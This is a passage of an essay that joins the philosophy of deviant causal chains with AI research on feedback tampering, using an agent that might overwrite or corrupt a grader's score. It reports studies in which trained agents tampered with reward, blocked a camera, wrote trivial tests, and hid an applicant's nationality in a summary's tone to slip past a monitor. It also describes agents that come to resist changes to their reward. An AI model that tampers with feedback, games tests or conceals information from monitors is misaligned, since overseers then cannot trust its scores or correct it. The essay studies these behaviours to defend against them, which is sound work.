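The true overwrite separates the two ideas in the other direction. If the agent is certain that Mara would have filed a 9 anyway, it gains nothing by overwriting. The inequality then holds with nothing guaranteed, so under the definition the agent doesn't intend the 9, even though it deliberately typed the number into the file. If it thought Mara might give only a 6, it would intend the 9 in the settings where she would have given the 6. What the agent intends therefore depends on its doubts about Mara, which seem irrelevant to whether the entry is legitimate.

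Ward and colleagues say explicitly that they are defining the intention with which an agent acts, which is different from acting intentionally. They discuss a version of the nephew case and conclude that he did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because in his own model the pedestrian and his uncle are two people. That accounts for his mistake about identity but not his loss of control, which wasn't a decision. The gunman does intend his victim's death under the definition, since he wouldn't have fired if the death had been guaranteed anyway. The definition gives the same result whether a bullet or a pig then killed the man, so it identifies the agent's aim but doesn't solve the problem of the right way.

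It is useful in practice because it suggests a test. Under a second, behavioural definition, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome. Ward and colleagues apply this to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin, normally at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. One could similarly guarantee an agent a 9 and see whether it still writes to the file. If it stops, it was probably overwriting the file to get the score, but if it carries on, the overwriting may be a habit.

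The test can mislead if telling an agent that an outcome is guaranteed also affects it in other ways. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the test, GPT-4 had therefore intended the user to learn how. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have shown GPT-4 what the text was, or changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Telling an agent that its score is guaranteed could, for example, draw its attention to the scoring.

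### How an accident becomes a policy

An agent can start with no intention to corrupt its feedback and still end up doing so regularly. Suppose that one report in a hundred happens to contain the wording that triggers the bug. These reports get a 9, while the others average 5. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of report in proportion to its score. The odds that a report contains the wording then grow by a factor of 9/5 (1.8) each round. After eight rounds, more than half of the reports contain it, and after twelve, more than nine in ten do.

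Real training algorithms are more complicated, but this process does not depend on foresight. A reader's comment on the essay *Physics of RL* (2026) describes a more worrying version, in which an agent interferes with its reward at random, training makes the interference more common, and the behaviour eventually generalises into reliably setting the reward high and stopping anyone from changing it. Early luck can matter a great deal. The research group Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution an agent learns can depend on the strategies it happens to explore first.

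Interference strengthens a habit only if it changes the number that training uses. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) gives the example of an agent that raises the reward recorded in a log file without changing the reward used in training. This does not strengthen the habit, however much the agent wants the logged number to rise. In Mara's case the training process reads the file, so an overwritten score does strengthen whatever produced it, whether a plan or a stray keystroke.

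### Whether trained agents seek reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that agents will not necessarily end up wanting reward for its own sake, even if training keeps rewarding interference, because reward is the means by which training shapes an agent. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

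Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the press, and these were mostly about rubbish. Later the robot learns that the button exists and what it does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but its training has given it no reason to want that. It may even have a reason not to press the button, because a robot that cares about clearing rubbish can foresee that pressing it would make it stop caring about that.

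Turner answers the objection that training selects agents that get high reward by arguing that training selects equally for anything that reliably goes with high reward, such as reaching the bin. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it did not produce people who care about that above all.

Critics have attacked the argument's scope, and Turner later added a note limiting it to methods that adjust the agent's behaviour directly, without using a model of the world to plan. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) cites the writer Gwern, who replied to Turner that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. A clear example is an algorithm that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Language models raise a different difficulty. The robot learned about its button after it had acquired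 other concerns, but a language model has usually read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner acknowledged in 2022 not having analysed that case.

Others think that reward-seeking has advantages that Turner underrated. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls it a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. *Physics of RL* models a competition between reasoning about reward and task-specific skills. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, then training on more varied tasks makes reasoning about reward more likely to win. With enough variety, it can win even if it is rare at first. The author admits that the model's strong simplifying assumptions are unrealistic,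 but the essay also reports that such reasoning has emerged in practice.

The disagreement is therefore partly about which agents people will build and how they will train them. Knowing only that an agent earns high reward can't settle the disagreement, because several kinds of agent would earn it equally well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists agents that seek reward or something close to it, agents that behave well in training as a means to some later goal, and agents with a mix of narrower motives that together happen to produce the rewarded behaviour.

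The two sides disagree less, however, about the accidental fault. Turner considers an agent that hits its reward button by chance while exploring early in training, and accepts the worry that training would make it more likely to hit the button again. He recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. That precaution makes sense only if feedback can corrupt an agent that was not seeking it.

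## The right way as a permitted route

Keeping a reward button out of an agent's reach closes one route to reward, whatever the agent intends. Some philosophers have tried to exclude deviant chains in a similar way, by restricting the route from a person's mind to the result. Engineers have a more developed version of this approach for learning agents. They diagram the routes by which an agent can affect its score, then train the agent so that only some of them count. They were not trying to define intentional action, so the comparison is an inference.

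### No gap between thought and movement

The climber's nervousness arises between his thought and the loosening of his hand. Myles Brand, whose proposal Keil discusses, wanted to rule out any such intermediate step. On Brand's view, a bodily movement is an action only if a mental event is its "proximate" cause, with nothing between that event and the start of the physiological process that moves the body.

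Keil objects that this excludes many ordinary actions, because a gap between a mental event and a movement doesn't normally stop the movement from being intentional. Brand could forbid only harmful gaps, but he would then have to spell out what must not happen in them. John Bishop doubts that the idea of a proximate cause makes any more sense than the idea of neighbouring points on a line, since there is always another point between any two.

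Searle requires the intention to remain effective throughout the action. For the part of the causal chain between mind and movement, this amounts to Brand's proposal and is too strict for the same reason. Outside the body, the requirement faces the problem of the bullet in flight.

Brand and Searle wanted a condition that would hold for every action. A designer has to regulate only one feedback channel, and has built much of it. So the designer may be able to provide the kind of list Keil asks Brand for, stating what is and isn't allowed to come between the agent's work and its score.

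### Drawing the routes

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams for this purpose. These are graphs that show what an agent's decision can affect and what the agent is trying to maximise. Suppose that Mara's score depends on her mood as well as on the quality of the report, and that the agent can put its effort into the report or into praising her. We can draw the diagram in four steps:

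1. Draw a decision node for what the agent chooses, which here is its submission.
2. Draw a utility node for what the agent maximises, which here is the filed score. No arrows leave a utility node.
3. Draw a node for everything else that matters, which here means quality and mood.
4. Draw an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, without making any loops. An arrow into the decision node stands for something the agent knows when it decides.

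This diagram has two routes from the submission to the score, one through quality and one through mood. We give every node except the decision a rule that determines its value from chance and the nodes pointing to it. The decision gets its rule when the agent adopts a policy. We set the score equal to quality plus mood. With these rules, we can work out what would happen if somebody set a node by hand. We ignore the arrows into that node and follow the arrows out of it.

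Suppose honest work produces quality of 6 and leaves Mara's mood at 0. Flattery takes time, so quality is only 3, but her mood rises to 5. An agent that maximises the score will flatter her, because 3 + 5 is more than 6.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its influence on X, taken apart from everything else its decision does, makes a difference to its utility. More exactly, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy π*, there is a decision d for which

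E[U_{X_d} | what the agent knows] ≠ E[U | what the agent knows]

Here X_d is the value X would take if the agent chose d, and U_{X_d} is the utility if X had that value while the agent otherwise followed π*. In the example, the optimal policy is flattery, which scores 8. If Mara's mood alone changed to what it would be after honest work, the score would fall to 3, so the agent has a control incentive on her mood. If the quality alone changed to what honest work produces, the score would rise to the top of Mara's scale, so the agent also has a control incentive on quality. The definition does not distinguish the welcome incentive on quality from the unwelcome one on mood.

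We can also use a graphical test, which needs no numbers. A diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. Such a path means that some set of rules for the nodes would produce the incentive, though the actual rules may not. Without one, no rules would. An earlier version of the theory, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), required only a path from X to the utility. That test also picks out things the agent would like to change but can't, such as the difficulty of the assignment.

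Control incentives are similar to intentions as Ward and colleagues define them, and similar graphical tests apply to both. But an intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas a control incentive concerns what an optimal policy could gain or lose through a variable.

The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that recommends posts and maximises clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, because posts change people's opinions. The indirect route gives the system a control incentive on opinions. It might find that emotional users are easier to predict, and so show posts that stir up emotion. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but still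 has a reason to offer posts the user would like. The model has to predict what the user would click on given their original preferences, so it must not reflect the effects of earlier posts.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the diagrams. Someone has to know the causal structure to draw them, although designers often know it for the parts they built. The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, so a path could be a serious danger or a negligible one.

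### Counting only some of the routes

In the recommender example, the designer removes a route by changing what the system is rewarded for. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this. They divide the world into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part, which consists of things that are hard to specify a reward for and that an agent could easily harm by deliberately influencing them. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it might be wrong even to write down which beliefs an agent should promote. The physical machinery that computes the reward is another, because changing it may let an agent escape any penalty for the change.

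Their method leaves the delicate part out of the agent's objective as a means, using an idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The path-specific effect of an action is its effect along chosen arrows only. Along every other arrow, things proceed as if the agent had taken some default action instead. If the designer excludes the arrows that lead from the agent's action into the delicate state Z, the objective for an action a is

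U_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε) − U_{π, ā}(ε)

where ā is the default action, π is the policy we assume for later steps, ε is the way chance turns out, and Z_ā is the value the delicate state would have had under the default. The second term is the same for every action, so it makes no difference to the choice. The agent therefore picks the action with the highest utility, calculated as if the delicate state had gone its default way.

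In the grading example, let the delicate state be Mara's mood and the default be a submission with no praise, which leaves her mood at 0. Honest work then counts as 6 + 0 = 6. Flattery counts as 3 + 0 = 3, even though Mara's actual score would be 8. An agent trained on these numbers will do the honest work. Somebody has to estimate the score Mara would have given without the praise, perhaps by removing the praise and showing the report to another grader.

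The default does not matter as long as mood only adds to the score. If Mara would have been in a good mood anyway, and that adds 2 points, honest work still scores higher, 8 to 5. The default does matter if mood and quality interact. Suppose Mara gives every report a 9 when she is cheerful. If the default is a cheerful Mara, both options count as 9, and the agent has no reason to write a good report.

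Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. The most principled is to simulate how the delicate state would develop under a policy the designer trusts. If that is too hard, the designer can use a rule for how the state usually changes, or hold it at its present value. In each case, the default must not depend on the action the agent is choosing, or the incentive will return.

They illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1, because the ice cream has melted by then. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary agent barges the person into the river, takes the short way and gets 10. With the person's position as the delicate state, the path-specific agent reasons as if the person will still be on the path after being barged, so it goes the long way and gets 1. A penalty for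 barging would also have worked in such a simple world, since a penalty of 11 would reduce the score for barging to −1. The method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to set the penalty.

The path-specific agent still observes where people are. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that acts at random a tenth of the time. When it accidentally knocked the person into the river, it then took the short way, and its average reward rose to 1.43. They regard this as usually desirable, since the harm is already done, but it is less clearly desirable for feedback. An agent that had accidentally put Mara in a mood to give everyone a 9 could take her mood as given from then on and stop working.

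#### When the incentive goes but the effect remains

Their second experiment used a simulated recommender from earlier work by David Krueger and colleagues. A population of small neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who clicked came back more often, and all users became more interested in whatever they were shown. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful, which favoured networks that made their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They chose which networks to copy using scores calculated as if preferences had followed their default course.

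All three ways of setting the default slowed the change in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and no appreciable effect on loyalty. Simulating a baseline policy worked slightly better than the other two. Preferences still changed, as they did even with a recommender that chose at random, because users in this simulation always come to like what they see. An accurate recommender changes preferences faster because it keeps showing users the same topic.

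An agent with no incentive to influence something may still influence it. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They add that stability is hard to prove and that earlier proposals relied on it implicitly. Mara's mood may well be unstable. If good reports happen to please her and being pleased makes her careless, her scores will get worse even without any attempt to please her.

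As an alternative, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, relative to how those preferences would have developed under a baseline policy. The limit would apply to side effects as well as deliberate influence, and it would count even shifts produced by good reasons. Someone still has to choose the baseline, which according to the proposal depends on the cultural and developmental context.

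### Blocking a route during training

Path-specific objectives require an estimate of what would have happened under the default. Some training methods block a route without explicitly calculating it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, describes one such method, which separates what the agent does from what it receives feedback about.

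Ordinarily an agent performs an action and learns from feedback on that same action. If the action interferes with the feedback, the agent is rewarded for interfering. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one, asks a supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer. This answer, the supervisor's approval, already accounts for long-term consequences, so training does not need to add up later rewards.

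Suppose the agent is equally likely to work or to tamper. The supervisor's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to any feedback that arrives while it is happening. With ordinary feedback, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, a question about working gets 1 if the agent was working when it asked and 11 if it was tampering, which average 6. A question about tampering gets 0 or 10, which average 5. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so working still scores higher and the agent learns to work.

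The proof has the same structure. If the agent performs action a and asks about action k, the feedback it reads is

δ(s, k) + c_{s′}

where δ(s, k) is the true approval of k in situation s, and c_{s′} is the corruption in the situation s′ that a brings about. The expected update contains the term E[c_{s′}] · E[∇ log π(k | s)], where the second factor is the average direction in which training would push the policy if every answer were the same. That average is zero, because making some actions more probable makes others less so. The corruption therefore cancels out on average, and the supervisor need not detect any tampering.

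Uesato and colleagues tested this in Kumar and colleagues' simulator, where the agent can push the blocks that store its feedback. The agent had to collect apples, including a large one behind a locked door. Uesato's team counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than a set threshold.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
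| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action performed | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on uncorruptible reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. A second version, based on a different learning algorithm, had a tampering rate of 12%. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which removed any reason to create opportunities for tampering later. Agents with ordinary approval tampered when they came across a block on the way to the apples. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time. The supervisor in these experiments was a network trained on the true rewards, so the results are evidence that decoupling works when approval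 is accurate, but not that people can supply such approval.

The cancellation also assumes that tampering changes every answer by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise the feedback on questions about themselves. In the grading example, praise that cheers Mara up may raise all her scores equally, but praise that convinces her that a courteous tone is a merit will raise the scores of flattering reports more than those of others, and decoupling will not remove the difference.

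#### Blocking routes through the future

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, concentrate on plans that take more than one step. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An agent might, for example, help to write the marking criteria in one step and then exploit a gap in them in the next. An evaluator who sees nothing wrong with the criteria might not notice. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the first step for making the second more profitable. In MONA each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

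ordinary objective: r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA objective: r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

In the causal influence diagram, later situations and rewards no longer lie on any path from the present action to the agent's objective. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent therefore has no control incentive on them. The agent can still follow long plans, but only when the overseer can see the point of each step.

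The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. It earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on good tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward and wrote better code.

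In the second setting, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. Changing the nationality changed this model's decisions but not the MONA model's. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality, but the penalty seems not to have caused the concealment, because the model also hid the nationality when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty.

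In the third setting, a grid world, the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how a fixed copy of the loan model decided after reading the summary, the agent learned to convey nationality to that copy, which reopened the blocked route. They expect a similar problem if an overseer consults a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, leading the overseer to approve a step without understanding why it would earn that reward. Approval is safest when it depends on whether the overseer thinks the plan is good rather than on how the plan turns out.

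MONA does not help with tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that looks up the expected answers. Flattery also takes a single step, and the diagram still contains a path from the action through the overseer to the approval, so the agent has an incentive to sway the overseer. MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that no overseer understands. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time.

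Later work has begun to test approval from imperfect overseers. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the released data for the camera world to confirm that ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of episodes and MONA with perfect approval in none. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath attributes this to too little training (at most a few thousand steps, versus about a million in the original). An agent that has barely learned to push boxes may not have learned to cheat either, so the result does not yet show that a learned overseer is safe.

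*DeepInnovator* (2026) trains a language-model agent to develop research ideas and blocks one route to higher reward. One model comments on each draft, and a separate reward model judges whether the next draft is better. The comments aren't used to calculate the reward, so the agent can't raise its reward by echoing them. The route through the reward model remains open, however, so the agent could still learn to write whatever that model scores highly.

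### Choosing which routes to permit

All of these methods require someone to decide first which routes are acceptable. Farquhar and colleagues admitted in their 2022 paper that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical question. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), which examines language models that imitate users with a given persona, depends on the same kind of decision. A persona should change some of a model's answers and leave others alone. To measure unwanted changes, the researchers first had to label which paths from persona to answer were admissible, and their results assume that these labels are correct.

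Path-specific objectives therefore can't define legitimacy on their own. They turn a judgement about which routes are legitimate into a training method. This is still useful, because a designer may be sure that Mara's mood should not count without having a general theory of why. They also improve on the intended conditions in Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering, which name a forbidden influence but don't give the designer a way to remove the reward for it.

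The verdict also depends on which variables the designer draws. Suppose the diagram has a single node for Mara's opinion of the report. Honest work, flattery and persuasion all affect the score through that node, so the control-incentive test gives the same result for all of them. The designer can either forbid the route, in which case good work earns nothing, or permit it, in which case flattery earns as much as it did before. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes an agent that wants to avoid being overruled by people, which it might do by complying with them or by influencing them. A diagram with one node for the chance of being overruled would represent both methods the same way.

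Splitting the node into one for Mara's mood and another for her beliefs about the report lets the designer exclude flattery that works through mood and keep persuasion. But flattery may also change her beliefs, if a pleased Mara starts to see merits that aren't there. The designer could split beliefs into those that rest on real features of the report and those that don't, but that would be drawing the distinction between persuasion and flattery by hand. How the two differ is a problem about influence on other minds, which the arrows in the diagram don't solve.

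Human action raises the same difficulty. We could permit the route from the trigger through the bullet to the victim and forbid the one through the pigs. This gives the right verdict for the gunman, but a bullet that bounces off a rock also takes the permitted route, unless we specify that route in more detail. For the climber, we could separate a route through his nervousness from one through a decision to let go, but only because we already know which of them makes the movement his own action. Farquhar and colleagues make a related point when they write that in real settings "it is unclear how to carve up reality".

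With a suitable diagram, the approach does well on several of the grading cases. Writing directly to the file bypasses Mara, so the overwritten score gains the agent nothing. In the true overwrite, the agent gets credit for the 9 that its report would have earned from Mara, but none for filing the number itself. This may satisfy both sides of the disagreement about that case, because it rewards the good report without rewarding the habit of overwriting. If the diagram separates Mara's surprise from her judgement, the slip also takes a forbidden route. The verdict on the replaced channel depends on how much detail the designer includes in the filing step, much as it depended on the wording of the plan.

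The accidental fault is harder to handle. The approach doesn't require the agent to intend anything, so a route through the bug can be illegitimate even if nobody aimed at it. But a designer who doesn't know about the bug won't draw it. The 9 will still get through if the training process uses the number in the file, but not if it uses a separate calculation of what Mara would have given, because that calculation includes only the routes the designer put into it. A list of permitted routes is therefore safer than a list of forbidden ones, provided that the designer can calculate the score from the permitted routes alone.

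That calculation often can't be checked by experiment because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, experiments generally can't determine path-specific effects beyond a single time step. The problem arises when the action changes a variable that then affects the score along both a permitted route and a forbidden one. Suppose a longer report contains more evidence, which should count, but also tires Mara, which should not. To find the permitted effect of writing at length, we would need to combine the evidence from the long report with the tiredness the short one would have caused in Mara on the same occasion, but no single run of events contains both. A designer can often rerun the same occasion with a different length in a simulation, but not with a real grader.

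*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* faces this problem because its researchers can't observe the internal steps between a persona and a model's answers. They avoid it by looking at answers that the persona should not affect at all. No permitted route leads from the persona to those answers, so any effect it has on them must come through a forbidden route, and an ordinary experiment can measure that effect. A designer could likewise give Mara and other graders the same report with and without praise. If the praise has no legitimate bearing on the score, the whole difference in scores is due to the forbidden route. This method works when a conversation only flatters Mara, but not when it also points out a real merit.

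Without such an experiment, the designer must use an approximation. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even a poor approximation removes the control incentive, as long as the assumed value of the delicate state does not depend on the agent's action. A bad guess about Mara's usual mood would make the training scores less accurate and might teach the agent the wrong things about good reports, but it would not give the agent a reason to flatter her.

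## The right way as tracking what the signal is about

Mara's scores may have little to do with the reports even if the agent has no reason to flatter her. If she gave every report a 6, flattery would gain nothing, but the agent would learn nothing about good reports either. Another group of accounts allows any causal route, as long as the signal would have changed to match if the thing it is about had been different.

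### Movements that fit the intention

In 1979 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed that an intention must "differentially explain" the movement it causes. Roughly, the laws connecting the two must make the movement a function of the intention, so that someone who knew the laws and the exact intention could work out the exact movement. The angle of a dimmer knob differentially explains a lamp's brightness, because the brightness is a function of the angle. Tripping over the lamp's cable also changes the brightness but doesn't differentially explain it, since the lamp goes out however one trips.

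In 1989 John Bishop expressed a similar idea in terms of what would have happened. His sensitivity condition requires that, over a wide enough range of alternatives, a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. (Both philosophers added clauses about chains that run through a second agent, which raise a separate problem.)

The climber fails both tests. If the thought of letting out a metre of rope, or of shifting the weight to his left hand, had unnerved him just as much, his grip would have slackened in the same way. We have to hold the mechanism fixed, because a climber whose nerves failed only at the thought of letting go would carry out his other intentions normally, and his movements would then mostly fit his intentions. The mechanism that actually operated was his nervousness, which could have produced only a slack hand.

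The test also gives plausible results for events outside the body. The case of the pigs fails, because they would not have gone after someone else if the gunman had aimed at that person. In Ginet's case, the ball would have gone towards the other corner if the footballer had aimed there, so it passes. The bullet that bounces off a rock into the victim's head fits the gunman's plan and takes a permitted route, but it fails because a shot at another man would not have bounced into that man's head.

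Fred's answer in the multiple-choice test shows why each link needs checking separately. The link from intention to movement is sound, because he would have filled in a different space if he had intended to. The fault occurred earlier, when his pencil slipped, so the letter he circled did not depend on the answer he favoured.

A harder case is a climber whose nerves make his hand tremble open by exactly the right amount whenever he thinks of letting out some rope, without his deciding to do it. The sensitivity condition counts this as intentional, and many readers will disagree. A defender can reply that such nerves would be an unusual means of controlling a hand. That reply works only if an unusual mechanism can replace a normal one, and the best-known argument that it can is about vision.

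### Lucky hallucinations and prosthetic eyes

A simple causal theory of vision holds that someone sees if and only if the scene before their eyes causes a visual experience that matches it. *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision* (Lewis, 1980) describes several counterexamples. In one, a wizard casts a spell that makes the person in front of him hallucinate at random, and by chance the hallucination matches the scene, which includes the wizard. In another, a blind man wears a light meter wired to electrodes in his brain. Whenever the scene is bright enough, the electrodes give him the experience of a certain landscape, and one day he happens to face a landscape like that. In both cases the scene causes a matching experience, but the person does not see.

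Paul Grice and others suggested that seeing requires the normal process, in which light forms an image on the retina and signals travel up the optic nerve. Lewis objects that this would rule out seeing with a prosthetic eye. A small camera, a computer and electrodes could give a blind person experiences that match whatever is in front of them, and Lewis thinks this person would see. Some sighted people might also have visual systems that work on different principles from everyone else's. We could stretch "normal" to include these cases, but Lewis says we would know how far to stretch it only because we already knew which processes let people see.

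How often a process works doesn't matter either. A prosthetic eye with a loose wire might work only once, but its owner would still see on that occasion. A run of lucky hallucinations, though very improbable, could go on for years without becoming sight.

For Lewis, the difference is that in genuine seeing a different scene would have caused a different experience to match. He states the requirement in two parts. There must be a large class of possible scenes, divided into many subclasses, such that

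1. any scene in the class would cause an experience that closely matches it, and
2. scenes in different subclasses would cause different experiences.

The second condition is there because seeing is a capacity to tell things apart. An experience of total darkness matches every pitch-dark scene, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. The light meter fails both conditions, since it produces the same landscape for every bright scene. An ordinary eye meets both, even though some scenes, such as a laser beam aimed at the pupil, would destroy it. Both conditions are matters of degree, and Lewis accepts that there will be borderline cases.

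The dependence must also run in the right direction. Lewis imagines a computer that predicts a man's random hallucinations a few seconds ahead and lights up a screen in front of him to match. His experience always matches the screen, but he does not see the screen, because his experience doesn't depend on it. Feedback can go wrong in a similar way, although the parallel is an inference. If the designer looked at the filed scores and adjusted the standards until the scores came out right, the scores would match the merits without depending on them.

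### A censor who never acts

In the hardest of Lewis's cases, a man's eyes work perfectly, and the scene in front of him causes a matching experience in the usual way. But a censor is standing by to make sure he has exactly this experience. If the scene had been different, the censor would have produced the same experience by other means. Since the scene happens to cause the experience the censor wants, the censor does nothing.

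The man's experience does not depend on the scene, so Lewis has to conclude that he is not seeing. One might object that the censor does nothing, and that if the scene were different and the censor still idle, the man's experience would change to match. Lewis replies that the censor's idleness is one of the causes of the actual experience, and that we have no good reason to hold it fixed when we imagine a different scene. He decides the case on the ground that the man cannot tell scenes apart by sight.

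Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, calls this verdict wrong and reports that most people consulted agreed. Le Catt keeps the rest of Lewis's theory but allows the experience to depend on the scene in steps. The censor checks the chain before some stage on the way to the brain and would intervene only after that stage. If the scene had been different, the stage would have been different. If the stage alone had been different, the censor would already have checked the chain and would not have intervened, so the experience would have been different too. Each step therefore depends on the one before, even though the experience does not depend directly on the scene. In the wizard case, the experience depends on the scene neither directly nor in steps, so the man still does not see.

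Retraction Watch's *After 35 years, philosophy journal corrects article…by a cat* explains that Bruce Le Catt was Lewis's cat and that the reply was Lewis's inside joke. The argument is still serious, though Le Catt acknowledges that it requires the censor to be separate from the mechanism of sight. If the censor is part of that mechanism, stepwise dependence gives no clear answer.

The same dispute could arise over a score. Suppose Mara reads a report worth a 9 and enters a 9. A faulty program checks each entry before it reaches the file and changes anything other than a 9 to a 9. This time it changes nothing. Le Catt's answer seems better for deciding whether to keep this score, because the 9 came from her judgement of the report by a chain that worked at every step. But Lewis's answer is better for deciding whether to train on this channel, since training will use thousands of reports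 and the program will change her score for the next one worth a 6.

### Causes with the right amount of detail

In *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, McDonnell looks for the fault in how we describe the cause, using the philosopher Stephen Yablo's idea of proportionality. Sophie, a pigeon, has learned to peck at all and only red things, and she pecks at a scarlet triangle. Saying she pecked because it was scarlet wrongly suggests that she would not have pecked at a crimson one, and saying she pecked because it was coloured wrongly suggests that she would have pecked at a blue one. The proportional cause is that the triangle was red, which is enough for the peck and no more specific than it needs to be.

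Peacocke described a man on a hallucinogen standing among redwoods. Their scent gives him a vivid image of redwoods that happens to match the trees around him. McDonnell points out that any other arrangement of the trees, or a synthetic scent, would have produced the same image. The proportional cause is therefore the scent, not the exact arrangement that the image matches. Similarly, the thought of deliberately harming someone unnerves the climber, whatever the details about ropes and grips. Without those details, the thought no longer matches what his hand does.

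This works for the climber as Davidson describes him, but a slightly different climber is a problem for it. McDonnell also mentions Alice, a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things, so that for her scarlet is the proportional cause. A climber could resemble Alice by being calm about harming people in general and panicking only at the thought of loosening his hold. For him the specific thought is proportional to the panic, and the panic to the slackening, but he still doesn't let go intentionally. The sensitivity condition excludes him if we hold the mechanism fixed.

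McDonnell raises a different worry. We say that drinking hemlock caused Socrates' death, although many other poisons would also have killed him. If only proportional causes were real causes, that statement would be false. If proportionality is only a guide to what is most informative to say, the deviant chains are still causal and the counterexamples stand. McDonnell advises leaving that dispute to others and adding a clause to the theory of action that requires the causal connections to be proportional.

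We can also use proportionality to examine a score by looking for the most general fact that would still have produced it. For Mara's slip, that fact is only that the report startled her. For the flattered grader, it includes the praise, and for an ordinary grade, it should be the report's merit.

### True and observed rewards

In 2017, Everitt and colleagues modeled this kind of dependence mathematically as a corrupt reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward for each state. Their model adds a corruption function, C_s, which turns the true reward in each state into the one the agent observes.

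We can apply this to three reports, using Mara's scale of 0 to 10 and comparing three channels:

| What the report merits | Mara judges and her score reaches the file | The agent always files a 9 | The agent files what the report merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

When Mara judges accurately, the corruption function leaves every score unchanged. When the agent always files a 9, the function turns every score into a 9. Both channels give a 9 to a report worth 9, so nobody could tell from that one entry which channel produced it. In that case, the constant 9 is the counterpart of a lucky hallucination. The true overwrite could come from either of the last two channels.

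Everitt and colleagues note that one could also define the model by listing the true and observed reward of every state, leaving the corruption function implicit. This doesn't affect how much reward an agent earns. But if a channel were stuck at 9 in a state whose true reward is also 9, the fault would not appear in the list. In their assumptions, Everitt and colleagues call a state non-corrupt when C_s leaves every possible reward unchanged. This definition is much closer to what Lewis requires of sight.

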